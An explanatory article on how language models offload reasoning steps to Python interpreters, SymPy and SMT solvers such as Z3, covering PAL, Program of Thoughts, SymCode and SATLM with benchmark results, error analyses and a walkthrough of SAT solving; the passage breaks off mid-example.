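# Code, Solvers and Formal Languages as Reasoning Steps in Large Language Models

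## What does it mean for a language model to hand part of its reasoning to a program?

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token that could follow, the software around it picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the text is complete. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026), a tutorial on joining language models to exact solvers, describes using a model as text completion, in which the question starts a text and the answer continues it. The cycle doesn't include a calculator, so the model does any arithmetic by predicting tokens.

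Language models often fail on questions that take several steps if they have to answer at once. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved examples before the question, with the intermediate steps written out. The model then wrote out its own steps in ordinary text, which are called a chain-of-thought. One problem asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Without worked steps in the prompt, the model answered 27. With them, it wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 15.6 to 46.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, according to figures collected in *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024). Since late 2024, developers have also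 trained reasoning models, which write a long chain-of-thought before they answer, without needing examples in the prompt.

Wei and colleagues also tested what the steps contribute. When the model wrote only a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, accuracy stayed about where it was without any steps, so extra length alone does not explain the gain. When the model wrote only the equation and then the answer, accuracy rose on problems of one or two steps but hardly changed on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues concluded that the GSM8K questions were too hard for the model to turn into an equation without first reasoning in words. The finding concerns 2022 models, but it matters for any method that asks a model to write in a formal language.

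A language model can write good reasoning steps and still reach a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and judged 46 percent of the reasoning chains almost correct, with only a calculation error, a mix-up of symbols or one missing step. The other 54 percent contained major errors of understanding or coherence. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method of writing the steps as Python code, tested the effect of harder arithmetic by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. In 16 of the 25 cases examined, a model wrote nearly identical reasoning for the easy and hard versions but got the harder arithmetic wrong.

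### Why the sum goes wrong

Language models usually get short sums right but make more errors as the numbers get longer. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four models with no special training in arithmetic, three of them quite small, scored between 98.5 and 100 percent on simple additions and subtractions. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers of the same length and give only the answer, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model that worked without code, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Rewording the prompt did not help much.

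Two causes together account for 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's.

One cause of errors in addition is a wrong carry. People add from right to left, so they know whether to carry before they write the next digit. A language model writes from left to right, so it must determine the carry before it writes the digits that produce it. To get the leading digit right in 14 + 25 = 39 and 14 + 26 = 40, for example, it must first determine whether the units add up to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues found that errors cluster in these borderline columns, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. For some models the errors look independent. If such a model fails at each borderline column with probability p, it gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 - p)^n. At a hypothetical failure rate of 2 percent, it would get a 75-digit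 sum, which typically has about 15 borderline columns, right only 74 percent of the time.

The other cause is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places. Tokenization seems to play a part. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, leaving one or two over unless the number's length is a multiple of three, and the model's accuracy is clearly higher when the length is a multiple of three.

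*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When Alibaba's small Qwen models got a low-order digit wrong, the digit usually still had the right parity, such as an even digit in place of another even digit. Occasional slips in long multiplication would give no reason to expect this pattern. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes such errors to models matching patterns rather than following an arithmetic algorithm.

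Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was allowed to run code. It usually wrote a short Python script, and accuracy stayed near 100 percent. The few errors occurred when the model either did not call the tool or miscopied the result.

### Parsing, planning and execution

*SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that passes problems to a solver, divides problem solving into three parts. Parsing turns the wording into a representation of what is given and what the question asks. Planning finds a sequence of steps from there to the answer. Execution carries out those steps, including any calculation.

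Consider a small problem. Pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5. Mia buys 12 items for 46 dollars. How many notebooks does she buy? A chain-of-thought might run like this:

> If all 12 items were pens, they would cost 3 × 12 = 36 dollars. Mia paid 46 dollars, which is 10 dollars more. Each notebook costs 2 dollars more than a pen, so she bought 10 / 2 = 5 notebooks.

The model did everything itself here. It read the prices correctly (parsing), thought to treat all the items as pens (planning) and calculated 36, 10 and 5 (execution).

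The same solution as a Python program looks like this:

```
items = 12
total = 46
pen = 3
notebook = 5
answer = (total - pen * items) / (notebook - pen)
```

Python now does the arithmetic and returns 5.0, but the model still has to work out the last line, because the problem doesn't say to subtract 36 from 46 or divide by the difference in price. If the model gets this rearrangement wrong, the answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. Code of this kind is an imperative program, which specifies step by step how to compute the answer.

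In the third version the model writes down only the conditions, with p for pens and n for notebooks:

```
p + n = 12
3p + 5n = 46
find n
```

This is a declarative specification, which states what must be true of the answer without giving a procedure for finding it. Each line corresponds to a sentence of the problem, and a solver finds the answer.

| Form | Parsing | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
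| Chain-of-thought | model | model | model |
| Imperative program | model | model | interpreter |
| Declarative specification | model | solver | solver |

Ye and colleagues define the solver's job exactly. Let Φ be the model's version of the facts and Q the quantity in question. The solver looks for a value a such that every assignment of the variables that satisfies Φ also makes Q equal to a:

∀V. (Φ ⇒ Q = a)

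V stands for all the variables, here p and n. Only p = 7 and n = 5 satisfy both equations, so a = 5. The solver is sound, meaning that any assignment it returns satisfies the formula, so the answer is correct by construction.

The solver's answer is correct for the equations, but the equations may not match the problem. Suppose the model swaps the prices and writes 5p + 3n = 46. The solver finds p = 5 and n = 7, meaning seven notebooks, and raises no error because the swapped system is valid algebra. The solver handles the planning and execution, but the model still has to parse the problem correctly.

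Ye and colleagues argue that parsing is the easier part to leave with the model, since a specification stays closer to the problem's wording than a solution does. Bare equations did poorly in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, which seems to count against this, but there the model had to compress the whole solution into an equation and then evaluate it as well. Ye and colleagues let the model write one condition at a time, with comments in ordinary language between the formulas, and found that the comments made the translation more faithful.

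Planning gets harder quickly as problems grow. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model without tools had to combine three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It often made calculation errors in both cases, but planning errors were much more common with four numbers. An interpreter would fix the calculation errors but not the planning errors.

The same programming language can be used both imperatively and declaratively. Ye and colleagues have the model write its constraints in Python syntax because models are trained on so much Python. A Python program can also try every number of notebooks from 0 to 12 and keep the one that costs 46 dollars. This is still imperative because the model has chosen a plan, though a crude one that needs no algebra.

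### Interpreters, solvers and proof checkers

An interpreter, such as Python's, runs instructions in order and returns the output. A solver takes a set of conditions and searches for values or deductions that satisfy them. A proof checker, such as Lean, takes a finished proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. For Mia's purchase, a checker could confirm a proof that the two equations force n to be 5, but someone or something else would have to supply that proof.

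Solvers differ in the kinds of conditions they accept. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of true-or-false statements can be true. For example, "Ann or Ben is coming, and Ann is not" is satisfiable, because it is true if Ben comes without Ann. Szeider notes that modern SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. SMT, short for satisfiability modulo theories, adds numbers, strings and other data types, along with a theory that defines symbols such as + and <. Ye and colleagues use Z3, an SMT solver, though they call all such tools "SAT solvers". The pens and notebooks problem is an SMT problem over the integers. It is also a small constraint satisfaction problem, a problem of finding values for several variables that together meet a list of conditions. Timetables and seating plans are larger examples.

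First-order logic is a language for statements about objects and their relations, with words for "every" and "some". Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, gives the example "Every prime greater than two is odd", which becomes

∀x. prime(x) ∧ more(x, 2) → odd(x)

Liang points out that the language cannot express even "How many primes are less than 10?", because the question requires building a set and counting its members.

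A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small formal language for one kind of problem. PDDL is used for planning tasks and MiniZinc for constraint problems. In MiniZinc, the single line `constraint alldifferent(queens)` requires ten queens on a chessboard, one in each column, to stand in different rows.

### Semantic parsing, calculators and the word "neuro-symbolic"

The declarative division of labour is almost as old as artificial intelligence. Bobrow's MIT doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (1964), describes STUDENT, a program that read algebra story problems in a restricted subset of English, turned them into simultaneous equations and solved those. Asked for two consecutive numbers that add up to 111, it found 55 and 56. If it could not solve the equations, it asked the user for more information. Bobrow justified English input by arguing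 that a programming language can express only a method for finding a solution, whereas a natural language can describe the problem itself and leave the method to the machine. The same argument would also support declarative prompting today.

Semantic parsing is the translation of sentences into formal expressions that a program can execute. In Liang's running example, "What is the largest prime less than 10?" becomes the logical form max(primes ∩ (-∞, 10)), which a program executes to get 7. Liang stresses that translation and execution are separable, since a person can understand the question without working out the answer. Early systems such as LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks, and SHRDLU, which moved blocks in a toy world, relied on hand-written rules and did not carry over well to wider domains. From the 1990s on, researchers trained parsers on sentences paired with logical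 forms, and later on questions paired with only their answers. These parsers still needed a grammar that listed the possible translations, and they had to learn which ones to prefer. Liang's toy grammar includes a bad rule that maps "largest" to the minimum, which yields a logical form that runs without error and returns 2. A large language model needs neither the grammar nor the special training set, because a few examples in the prompt are enough to show it the target language. However, it can still produce a wrong translation that runs.

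A separate line of work attached calculators to neural networks. In *Giving BERT a Calculator* (2019), a reading-comprehension model scored candidate operations, such as the sum or difference of numbers in the passage, and a program executed the chosen one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the paper behind GSM8K, put the calculator inside the written solution. In an example reproduced in *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023), about a girl who sells clips to her friends, the expression 48/2=24 appears between double angle brackets in the middle of a sentence. At test time, whenever the model wrote such an expression, Python evaluated the part before the equals sign, and the result replaced the tokens the model would have produced. The model parsed and planned in words, and the calculator executed one operation at a time. PAL extends this from single operations to the whole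 solution.

All of these systems are neuro-symbolic because they combine a neural network with a program that manipulates symbols by explicit rules. The term also covers networks with logical rules built into their structure or training, but in the work on PAL, SATLM and their successors it means more narrowly that the network and the symbolic program remain separate and exchange text. Szeider presents this arrangement as a remedy for a weakness of solvers too. He quotes Eugene Freuder's 1997 account of the promise of constraint programming, "The user states the problem, the computer solves it", and observes that most users get stuck at stating the problem. They know what they want from a fair timetable but cannot write the constraints that define "fair". A language model that translates well would write those constraints for them.

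## How does a Python program take the place of written reasoning steps?

PAL (program-aided language models) modifies the worked examples used in chain-of-thought prompting. Gao and colleagues write a chain-of-thought example as a triple ⟨x, t, y⟩, where x is the question, t the written steps and y the answer. A PAL example is a pair ⟨x, t⟩ that omits the answer, and each step in t can be a line of ordinary language or a line of Python.

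One of their examples concerns Olivia, who has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each. The question is what remains of her money. In PAL's format, the solution is a short program like this one:

```
dollars = 23
bagel_count = 5
price_per_bagel = 3
spent = bagel_count * price_per_bagel
answer = dollars - spent
```

The number 8 does not appear in this text. After a handful of such examples, the model reads a new question and writes a program in the same pattern. The software around the model passes the program to a Python interpreter, which runs it once from top to bottom, and PAL's answer is the final value of `answer`. The examples leave out the final answer so that the model has no reason to calculate a result itself. Having the interpreter calculate the result matters a good deal, since accuracy on GSM8K fell to 23.2 percent when Gao and colleagues had the model write the program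 and then state its result without an interpreter.

The ordinary-language steps go into comments, text after a "#" that the interpreter skips. On word problems, the comments did not help when the variables had descriptive names, so Gao and colleagues left them out, as in the program above. They note that the interpreter could also run the program piece by piece and return each result to the model before the model writes the next piece, but they used a single run for simplicity.

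A program can take over more than arithmetic. One test question lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, three fridges and some other things, and asks how many vegetables there are. In the PAL version, the model decides which items are vegetables and writes a Python dictionary that pairs each one with its quantity. Python then adds up the quantities.

### Results with a 2022 model

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex language model for code. They gave the model the same example questions in each format, so the columns below differ mainly in format. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

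| Task | Answer only | Chain-of-thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 69.9 | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| Colored objects | 75.7 | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Date understanding | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Object counting | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |
| Repeat copy | 81.3 | 68.8 | 90.6 |

On GSM8K, PAL also scored 15 points above Google's much larger PaLM-540B with chain-of-thought. Its lead over Codex's own chain-of-thought was 6.4 points, which shrank to 2.4 (80.4 against 78.0 percent) when each method produced 40 solutions per question and gave the most common answer. The large percentage gap on repeat copy, where the model repeats words according to instructions, amounts to seven questions because the test has only 32.

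Code seems to suit counting and position tasks because it makes objects easier to refer to, which has little to do with arithmetic. In the colored objects task, a typical question is which color lies directly to the right of the stress ball. As the row of objects grew longer, chain-of-thought became less accurate while PAL stayed close to 100 percent. Gao and colleagues examined the probability the model assigned to each of its own tokens in 20 of these questions. In text, the rightmost object is "the fifth item" in one question and "the third item" in the next, so the model has to count correctly just to refer to it. In Python it is always `objects[-1]`, and the model assigned that expression high probability.

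### GSM-Hard

The widest gap in the table is on GSM-Hard, which Gao and colleagues made by enlarging one number in each GSM8K question. They attribute chain-of-thought's sharp drop in accuracy to arithmetic errors, since the written reasoning mostly stayed the same when the numbers grew. Giving the model worked examples with equally large numbers raised accuracy only from 23.3 to 23.8 percent.

But PAL lost almost 11 points too, which is odd, because Python handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits.

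This is partly because of how Gao and colleagues made the new reference answers. Recalculating 1,319 answers by hand would have taken too much work, so they reused the programs that PAL had already written for GSM8K. Where a program had given the right answer, they put the larger number into it and ran it again. For the other 29 percent of questions, they sampled more programs until one gave the right answer, and they wrote the last 50 answers themselves. This procedure assumes that a program that gives the right answer to the original question is itself correct. They checked 25 of these programs and found no mistakes.

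*An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning* (2024) later tested a small Code LLaMA model trained on mathematics, which scored 70.3 percent on GSM8K and 54.8 percent on GSM-Hard. A review of its first 50 failures found 25 wrong reference answers, typically because the program that produced the answer still contained an old number. Other questions no longer made sense. One asks how many cars are yellow in a bumper car rink that has 75 cars in total, 9,318,738 of them red. The reference answer is minus 46,593,607, and Codex, reasoning in text, got minus 55,828,829. Because GSM-Hard uses raw results like this as references, a model that sensibly rounds a fraction or drops a minus sign is marked wrong. When the graders compared raw results instead, the Code LLaMA model's score rose to 63.3 percent, and the study concluded that wrong references could account for the rest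 of the gap.

This probably gives programs a slight advantage on GSM-Hard, because they print raw results. That advantage is too small to explain their 38-point lead over chain-of-thought, so the main finding holds, but the exact GSM-Hard scores aren't very reliable.

Large numbers can also cause errors in the reasoning itself. In one of the inspected cases where the text changed, the question gave 2 dollars off each of three red baskets of food. With the original prices, Codex deducted 3 × 2 dollars. When another price in the question was in the millions, it deducted 18 × 2, using the price of a red basket instead of the number of baskets. An interpreter would not have corrected this mistake.

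Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how often wrong answers come from arithmetic rather than logic. They took 100 GSM8K questions and produced 50 variants of each at six levels, from numbers with as many digits as the originals up to numbers in the millions. Nine models answered in text. When an answer was wrong, GPT-4o translated the written reasoning into Python and the interpreter ran it. If the program gave the right answer, they attributed the error to arithmetic or a miscopied number. Otherwise they counted it as logical. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with this procedure in 197. Between the lowest and highest levels, logical errors rose by 14 percentage points for the small Gemma 2 2B, by about 4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by close to zero for GPT-4o. So the diagnosis of Gao and colleagues holds best for strong models, and a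 weak model that switches to code still makes some of the errors that large numbers cause.

### Names, steps and coding skill

Python doesn't care what a variable is called, but the model does. Gao and colleagues rewrote the examples in the prompt with single letters, so that Olivia's program became

```
a = 23
b = 5
c = 3
d = b * c
e = a - d
print(e)
```

Accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.8 to 59.0 percent when meaningless letters replaced the variable names, below the 63.1 percent that chain-of-thought reached in the same comparison. Adding comments such as "price of each bagel" raised it to 69.0 percent, with the letters still in place. The words appear to help the model connect the code to the question, and it makes little difference whether they are in the names or in the comments. Gao and colleagues point out that Codex had learned from human code, where most names are meaningful.

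The step-by-step layout matters even more. When the examples put each solution on a single line, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`, accuracy fell to 47.8 percent, even though the interpreter still did all the arithmetic. This fits the earlier result of Wei and colleagues, whose models did poorly when they had to turn a GSM8K question directly into an equation.

PAL also needs a model that can write code. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model for ordinary text, PAL solved 8.6 percent of GSM8K, while chain-of-thought solved 26.5 percent. With the next version, text-davinci-002, PAL solved 65.8 percent and chain-of-thought 46.9 percent. PAL's lead narrowed to 4.5 points with text-davinci-003, mostly because that model was much better at reasoning in text.

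### Program of Thoughts

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) presented nearly the same method shortly after PAL. Its examples also pair questions with short multi-step programs that use descriptive names, and an interpreter produces the answer. With the same Codex model, the two methods score about the same on GSM8K (71.6 percent for Program of Thoughts, 72.0 for PAL) and GSM-Hard (61.8 and 61.2), but Program of Thoughts is about six points ahead on SVAMP and on ASDiv, another set of word problems. The choice of examples may explain part of that lead. Chen and colleagues wrote 10 to 20 examples for each dataset and kept the 4 to 8 that worked best on a small validation set, whereas Gao and colleagues reused examples from earlier chain-of-thought papers where they could, and they note this difference between the studies.

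Chen and colleagues argue that code does more than prevent arithmetic slips, because models are also bad at repetition. If a model gets each addition right 90 percent of the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, while a Python loop of a few lines gets them all right. Models also struggle to solve cubic equations in text, but the programs can call SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In the pens and notebooks problem, a program could declare `notebooks` as an unknown, write the cost as 3 × (12 - notebooks) + 5 × notebooks, and use SymPy to find the value that makes it 46. SymPy then rearranges the equation, so it takes over some of the planning as well, even though the program around the equation is still imperative.

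Two other features set the method apart from PAL. First, it has a version whose prompt contains only an instruction and no examples. In this version, the model tended to fall back on chain-of-thought by writing all its reasoning as comments, so Chen and colleagues made the "#" token slightly less probable, which kept it writing code. Second, the model can continue in words after the program has run, if the question requires it. In a problem about two trains, the program calculates that they meet after 2.05 hours, and the model then converts this into a clock time after 11 a.m. to match the multiple-choice options.

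Across seven datasets, Program of Thoughts averaged 68.9 percent against 56.7 for chain-of-thought, a gain of about 12 points. The gain was around 8 points on word problems and around 15 on questions about company finances, which involve figures in the millions. On FinQA, one of the financial datasets, the score rose from 40.4 to 64.5 percent. The version without examples also gained about 12 points, with GPT-3 on word problems. With GPT-4, the gain was later smaller on easier tests such as SVAMP, where code scored 97.4 percent and text 97.0, but code still led by 12 points on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

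Adding a calculator to written reasoning gives only a small part of the gain from writing programs. When Chen and colleagues used one to correct the equations in Codex's written chains, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 63.1 to 65.4 percent, while programs reached 71.6 percent. They attribute the remaining gap to the calculator set-up, which is rigid and misses many of the calculations in free text. Writing code may also improve the reasoning itself, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

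They also sorted the AQuA questions by type. Programs helped most with equations, iteration, symbolic manipulation and combinatorics. The two methods did about equally well on plain arithmetic, probability and geometry.

The ablations agree closely with those for PAL, which adds some support because a different group ran them with different prompts. Replacing descriptive variable names with letters lowered GSM8K accuracy from 71.6 to 60.2 percent, and asking for one final equation lowered it to 45.8. On SVAMP, where questions involve fewer variables, meaningless names lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Small open models of the time did poorly, with 16-billion-parameter CodeGen models solving 8 to 13 percent of GSM8K this way.

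Once an interpreter does the arithmetic, most of the remaining errors come from misreading the problem. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on TAT-QA, which asks about tables and text from financial reports. In 47 percent the program had the right formula but used a wrong value, in 33 percent the formula was wrong, and in 15 percent both were wrong. They judged the remaining 5 percent to be correct answers after all. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limit for PAL, since an interpreter can't tell whether a program states the problem correctly. Running model-written code also carries a practical risk. A program could delete files, for instance, so Chen and colleagues blocked programs from importing extra modules.

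### SymCode

Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025), in *SymCode*, took the approach to competition mathematics and added checks and repairs. Their prompt contains no worked examples. It tells the model to reply with a single Python script that uses SymPy, to explain each step in comments, to declare what kind of number each unknown is, and to test the solution before printing it. A script in this style for the pens and notebooks problem might look like this:

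```
import sympy as sp
# p pens at 3 dollars, n notebooks at 5 dollars
p, n = sp.symbols('p n', integer=True, nonnegative=True)
s = sp.solve([p + n - 12, 3*p + 5*n - 46], [p, n])
# check the solution against the conditions
assert s[p] + s[n] == 12
assert 3*s[p] + 5*s[n] == 46
print(s[n])
```

SymPy works with exact expressions, so the square root of 2 stays a square root instead of becoming 1.414, and rounding errors cannot build up. An `assert` line stops the script with an error if its condition is false. The extended version, SymCode+, sends the error message back to the model with a request to debug the code, and repeats this until the script runs or the model has used its two or three attempts.

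The checks depend on the model having read the problem correctly. If the model swaps the two prices, it will most likely swap them in the `assert` line as well, and the script will output seven notebooks with every check passed. The full script that Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues print has a similar weakness. The problem gives a triangle with sides 4, 6 and 8, adds outward squares on two of the sides, and asks for the distance between two of their corners. The assertions confirm that the triangle's third corner lies at the right distances from the other two, but SymPy had just used those distances to find that corner. The assertions don't test where the squares are, although the model had to work that out itself. The model placed them correctly, and its answer, 2√10, is right.

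Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues compared SymCode with three ways of prompting for text: ordinary chain-of-thought, tree of thoughts, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and drops the weak ones, and decomposition into smaller problems. The tests were MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, OlympiadBench, with olympiad problems, and AIME, an American contest for strong school students. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, the best of their three models:

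| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 93.4 | 63.2 | 51.6 |
| Tree of thoughts | 88.2 | 68.0 | 51.7 |
| Decomposition | 91.2 | 64.0 | 48.3 |
| SymCode | 90.8 | 76.8 | 61.7 |
| SymCode+ | 91.4 | 80.0 | 65.0 |

SymCode's headline gain of 13.6 points is over chain-of-thought on OlympiadBench. Its gain over tree of thoughts, the best text method on that benchmark, is 8.8 points. On MATH-500, the easiest set, chain-of-thought beat both versions of SymCode. With Llama 3.2, which writes weaker code, SymCode without the repair loop did worse than all three text methods on OlympiadBench. Adding the loop, which more than 28 percent of problems triggered, brought it level with the best of them.

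The results for the third model, gpt-oss-20b, are hard to take at face value. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues ran it at its highest reasoning setting and report 11.6 percent on AIME with chain-of-thought and 21.6 percent with SymCode+. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports about 92 percent for the same model on the same two years of the contest, at the same setting and without tools, and about 40 percent at the lowest setting. Something in the SymCode set-up evidently held the model back, so its gain is weak evidence about the effect of code. The discrepancy also casts some doubt on the text baselines in general.

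There is also no direct comparison with PAL. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues left it out because early trials suggested that it does poorly when answers are expressions rather than numbers. They say PAL uses code for calculation and SymCode uses it for reasoning, but PAL's program is already the whole solution, and Program of Thoughts already used SymPy. The most useful evidence on what is new is their AIME ablation, which removed components one after another. Accuracy fell from 65.0 to 61.7 percent without the repair loop, and to 58.5 without the assertions as well. Replacing SymPy with numerical Python then lowered it to 48.3, slightly below plain chain-of-thought. AIME supplied only 60 problems, so the repair loop accounts for two of them and SymPy for about six. For this kind of mathematics, exact algebra seems to matter more than the use of code itself.

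SymCode's scripts averaged 699 tokens, against 2,991 for chain-of-thought. Both averages understate the tokens generated because they exclude GPT-5-nano's hidden reasoning. Because that reasoning is hidden, it is also unclear how much of the solution the model had worked out in words before it wrote any code.

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues sorted GPT-5-nano's errors on AIME by hand and found different kinds of mistakes with each format. With tree of thoughts, 41.4 percent were arithmetic errors and 34.5 percent were faulty logic. With SymCode, 56.2 percent came from misunderstanding the problem and 31.3 percent from using the library incorrectly. In one tree-of-thoughts answer, the model had to count the rectangles inside a regular twelve-sided figure. It laid out a sensible plan but never carried it out, and gave 12 as the standard result in the contest literature. The correct answer is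 75. In a SymCode failure, the script was written to add up a list of number pairs as if they were single numbers, and Python stopped with an error that named the faulty line. A repair loop can use that message. It gets no such message when a script misstates the problem but runs to the end, and misunderstandings were the more common error with SymCode.

A program can give the correct answer even when its logic is unsound. *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025) examined the logic of programs written by language models as well as their output. Closed models mostly wrote programs based on the relevant mathematics, while open models often relied on memorized facts or tried every possibility. Every model wrote a smaller share of sound programs on harder problems.

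## What changes when the model states the problem and a solver finds the answer?

With PAL and Program of Thoughts, the model still has to plan the solution. In SATLM (satisfiability-aided language modeling), the model writes only the conditions and the question, and the solver Z3 finds the answer.

Ye and colleagues teach the model this format with worked examples in the prompt, as in PAL. Each example pairs a question with a commented specification. The model then writes a commented specification for the new question, and the surrounding software extracts the formulas and passes them to Z3.

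Take a small seating puzzle. Ann, Bob, Cy and Dee sit in a row, in seats 1 to 4 from left to right. Ann sits somewhere to the left of Bob. Cy sits next to Dee. Dee sits in seat 4. Where does Bob sit? A specification in SATLM's style might look like this:

```
people = [Ann, Bob, Cy, Dee]
seats = [1, 2, 3, 4]
seat = Function(people, seats)
# no two people share a seat
Distinct([p:people], seat(p))
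# Ann sits somewhere to the left of Bob
seat(Ann) < seat(Bob)
# Cy sits next to Dee
Or(seat(Cy) == seat(Dee) + 1, seat(Cy) == seat(Dee) - 1)
# Dee sits in seat 4
seat(Dee) == 4
# Where does Bob sit?
solve(seat(Bob))
```

The last line marks the query, which is what the question asks for. The syntax is a simplified version of Z3's Python interface, and a small parser rewrites it into code that Z3 accepts. No line describes how to find the answer, whereas an imperative program would need a method, such as looping over all 24 ways to seat four people and keeping those that fit the clues.

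The clues don't include the rule that no two people share a seat, so the model has to supply it. Without it, Ann and Bob could take seats that Cy and Dee already occupy, as long as Ann's is to the left of Bob's. Ye and colleagues found that Codex often filled in such unstated knowledge while it translated. For example, it took "animals" in one word problem to mean the chickens and cows together.

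### What counts as an answer

Ye and colleagues describe a problem as a triple (Φ, T, Q) of constraints, theory and query. In one of their examples, Φ is {x + y = 3, x - y = 1}, T covers equality and linear arithmetic over the integers, and Q is x - 2. Z3 finds x = 2 and y = 1, and the software substitutes these values into the query to get the answer, 0.

The condition for an answer a, that Q equals a in every assignment that satisfies Φ, is called entailment:

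Φ ⊨ Q = a

One valid seating plan with Bob in seat 2 doesn't prove that he has to sit there, because another plan might put him somewhere else. A solver can check for such a plan by adding the constraint that Bob is not in seat 2 and searching again. If no plan exists, he must be in seat 2.

This test fails when the constraints contradict each other. Contradictory constraints entail every conclusion because no assignment satisfies them, so the second search would confirm whichever seat the system proposed for Bob. The system therefore has to check separately that the constraints have at least one solution. SATLM already does this because it begins by having Z3 look for a solution.

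A solver can answer a yes-or-no question with two searches, one that adds the statement being tested to the constraints and one that adds its negation.

| Constraints plus the statement | Constraints plus its negation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| solution found | no solution | the statement is true |
| no solution | solution found | the statement is false |
| solution found | solution found | the constraints leave it open |
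| no solution | no solution | the constraints contradict each other |

In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), small models translated artificial logic questions into facts, rules and a query. Z3 ran each program once in one condition and twice in the other, with the query negated the second time. A single run can't distinguish a true statement from one the facts and rules leave open, because Z3 finds a solution in both cases.

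Multiple-choice questions need one such test per option. An LSAT question in SATLM's prompt describes a doctor who prescribes exactly five of nine treatments under a list of conditions, and asks which two treatments must accompany treatment O. The specification lists the conditions once, followed by five queries, one for each pair in the answer choices. The conditions entail only the correct pair.

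### How a solver searches

Trying every possibility works for 24 seating plans but quickly becomes impractical as puzzles grow. In a zebra puzzle, the solver has to match houses with properties such as their owners' names, cars and pets. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, measure the size of such a puzzle as (N!)^M for N houses and M properties. Six houses with six properties allow more than 10¹⁷ combinations.

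Modern SAT solvers avoid most of these combinations by using a method called conflict-driven clause learning. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) traces the method's history. The solver works with statements that are either true or false. The seating puzzle has sixteen of them, such as "Ann is in seat 1" and "Dee is in seat 4". Each constraint becomes one or more clauses, and a clause is a list of statements or negated statements, at least one of which must be true.

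The solver first draws every conclusion that the clauses force, a step called propagation. When all but one of the options in a clause are ruled out, the last one must hold. Propagation alone solves this puzzle. Dee is in seat 4, so Cy must be in seat 3, because there is no seat 5. That leaves seats 1 and 2 for Ann and Bob, and Ann is further left, so she takes seat 1 and Bob takes seat 2.

Without the clue about Dee, propagation soon stalls and the solver has to guess. Suppose it guesses that Ann is in seat 2. Then no one can sit in seat 1. Bob can't because he is to the right of Ann, and Cy and Dee can't because the only neighboring seat is taken. But four people have to fill four seats, so the guess causes a conflict. The solver withdraws the guess, which is called backtracking, and adds a new clause saying that Ann is not in seat 2. This clause follows from the original constraints, so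 it remains valid whatever the solver guesses next.

Solvers from before the late 1990s mostly backtracked without learning, and could run into the same conflict repeatedly in different parts of the search. A learning solver analyzes which guesses caused a conflict and can jump back over several at once. It also restarts often, dropping all its guesses but keeping the learned clauses, and occasionally deletes clauses that seem unlikely to help, to save memory. Fichte and colleagues cite a race between 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, which showed that better algorithms have mattered more than faster machines.

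If the solver derives a contradiction without relying on any guess, it has proved that the constraints have no solution. This is a much stronger result than searching for a solution and not finding one.

Z3 extends the method to numbers. Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, in *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, give the formula

(x > 0 ∨ y > 0) ∧ x + y < 0

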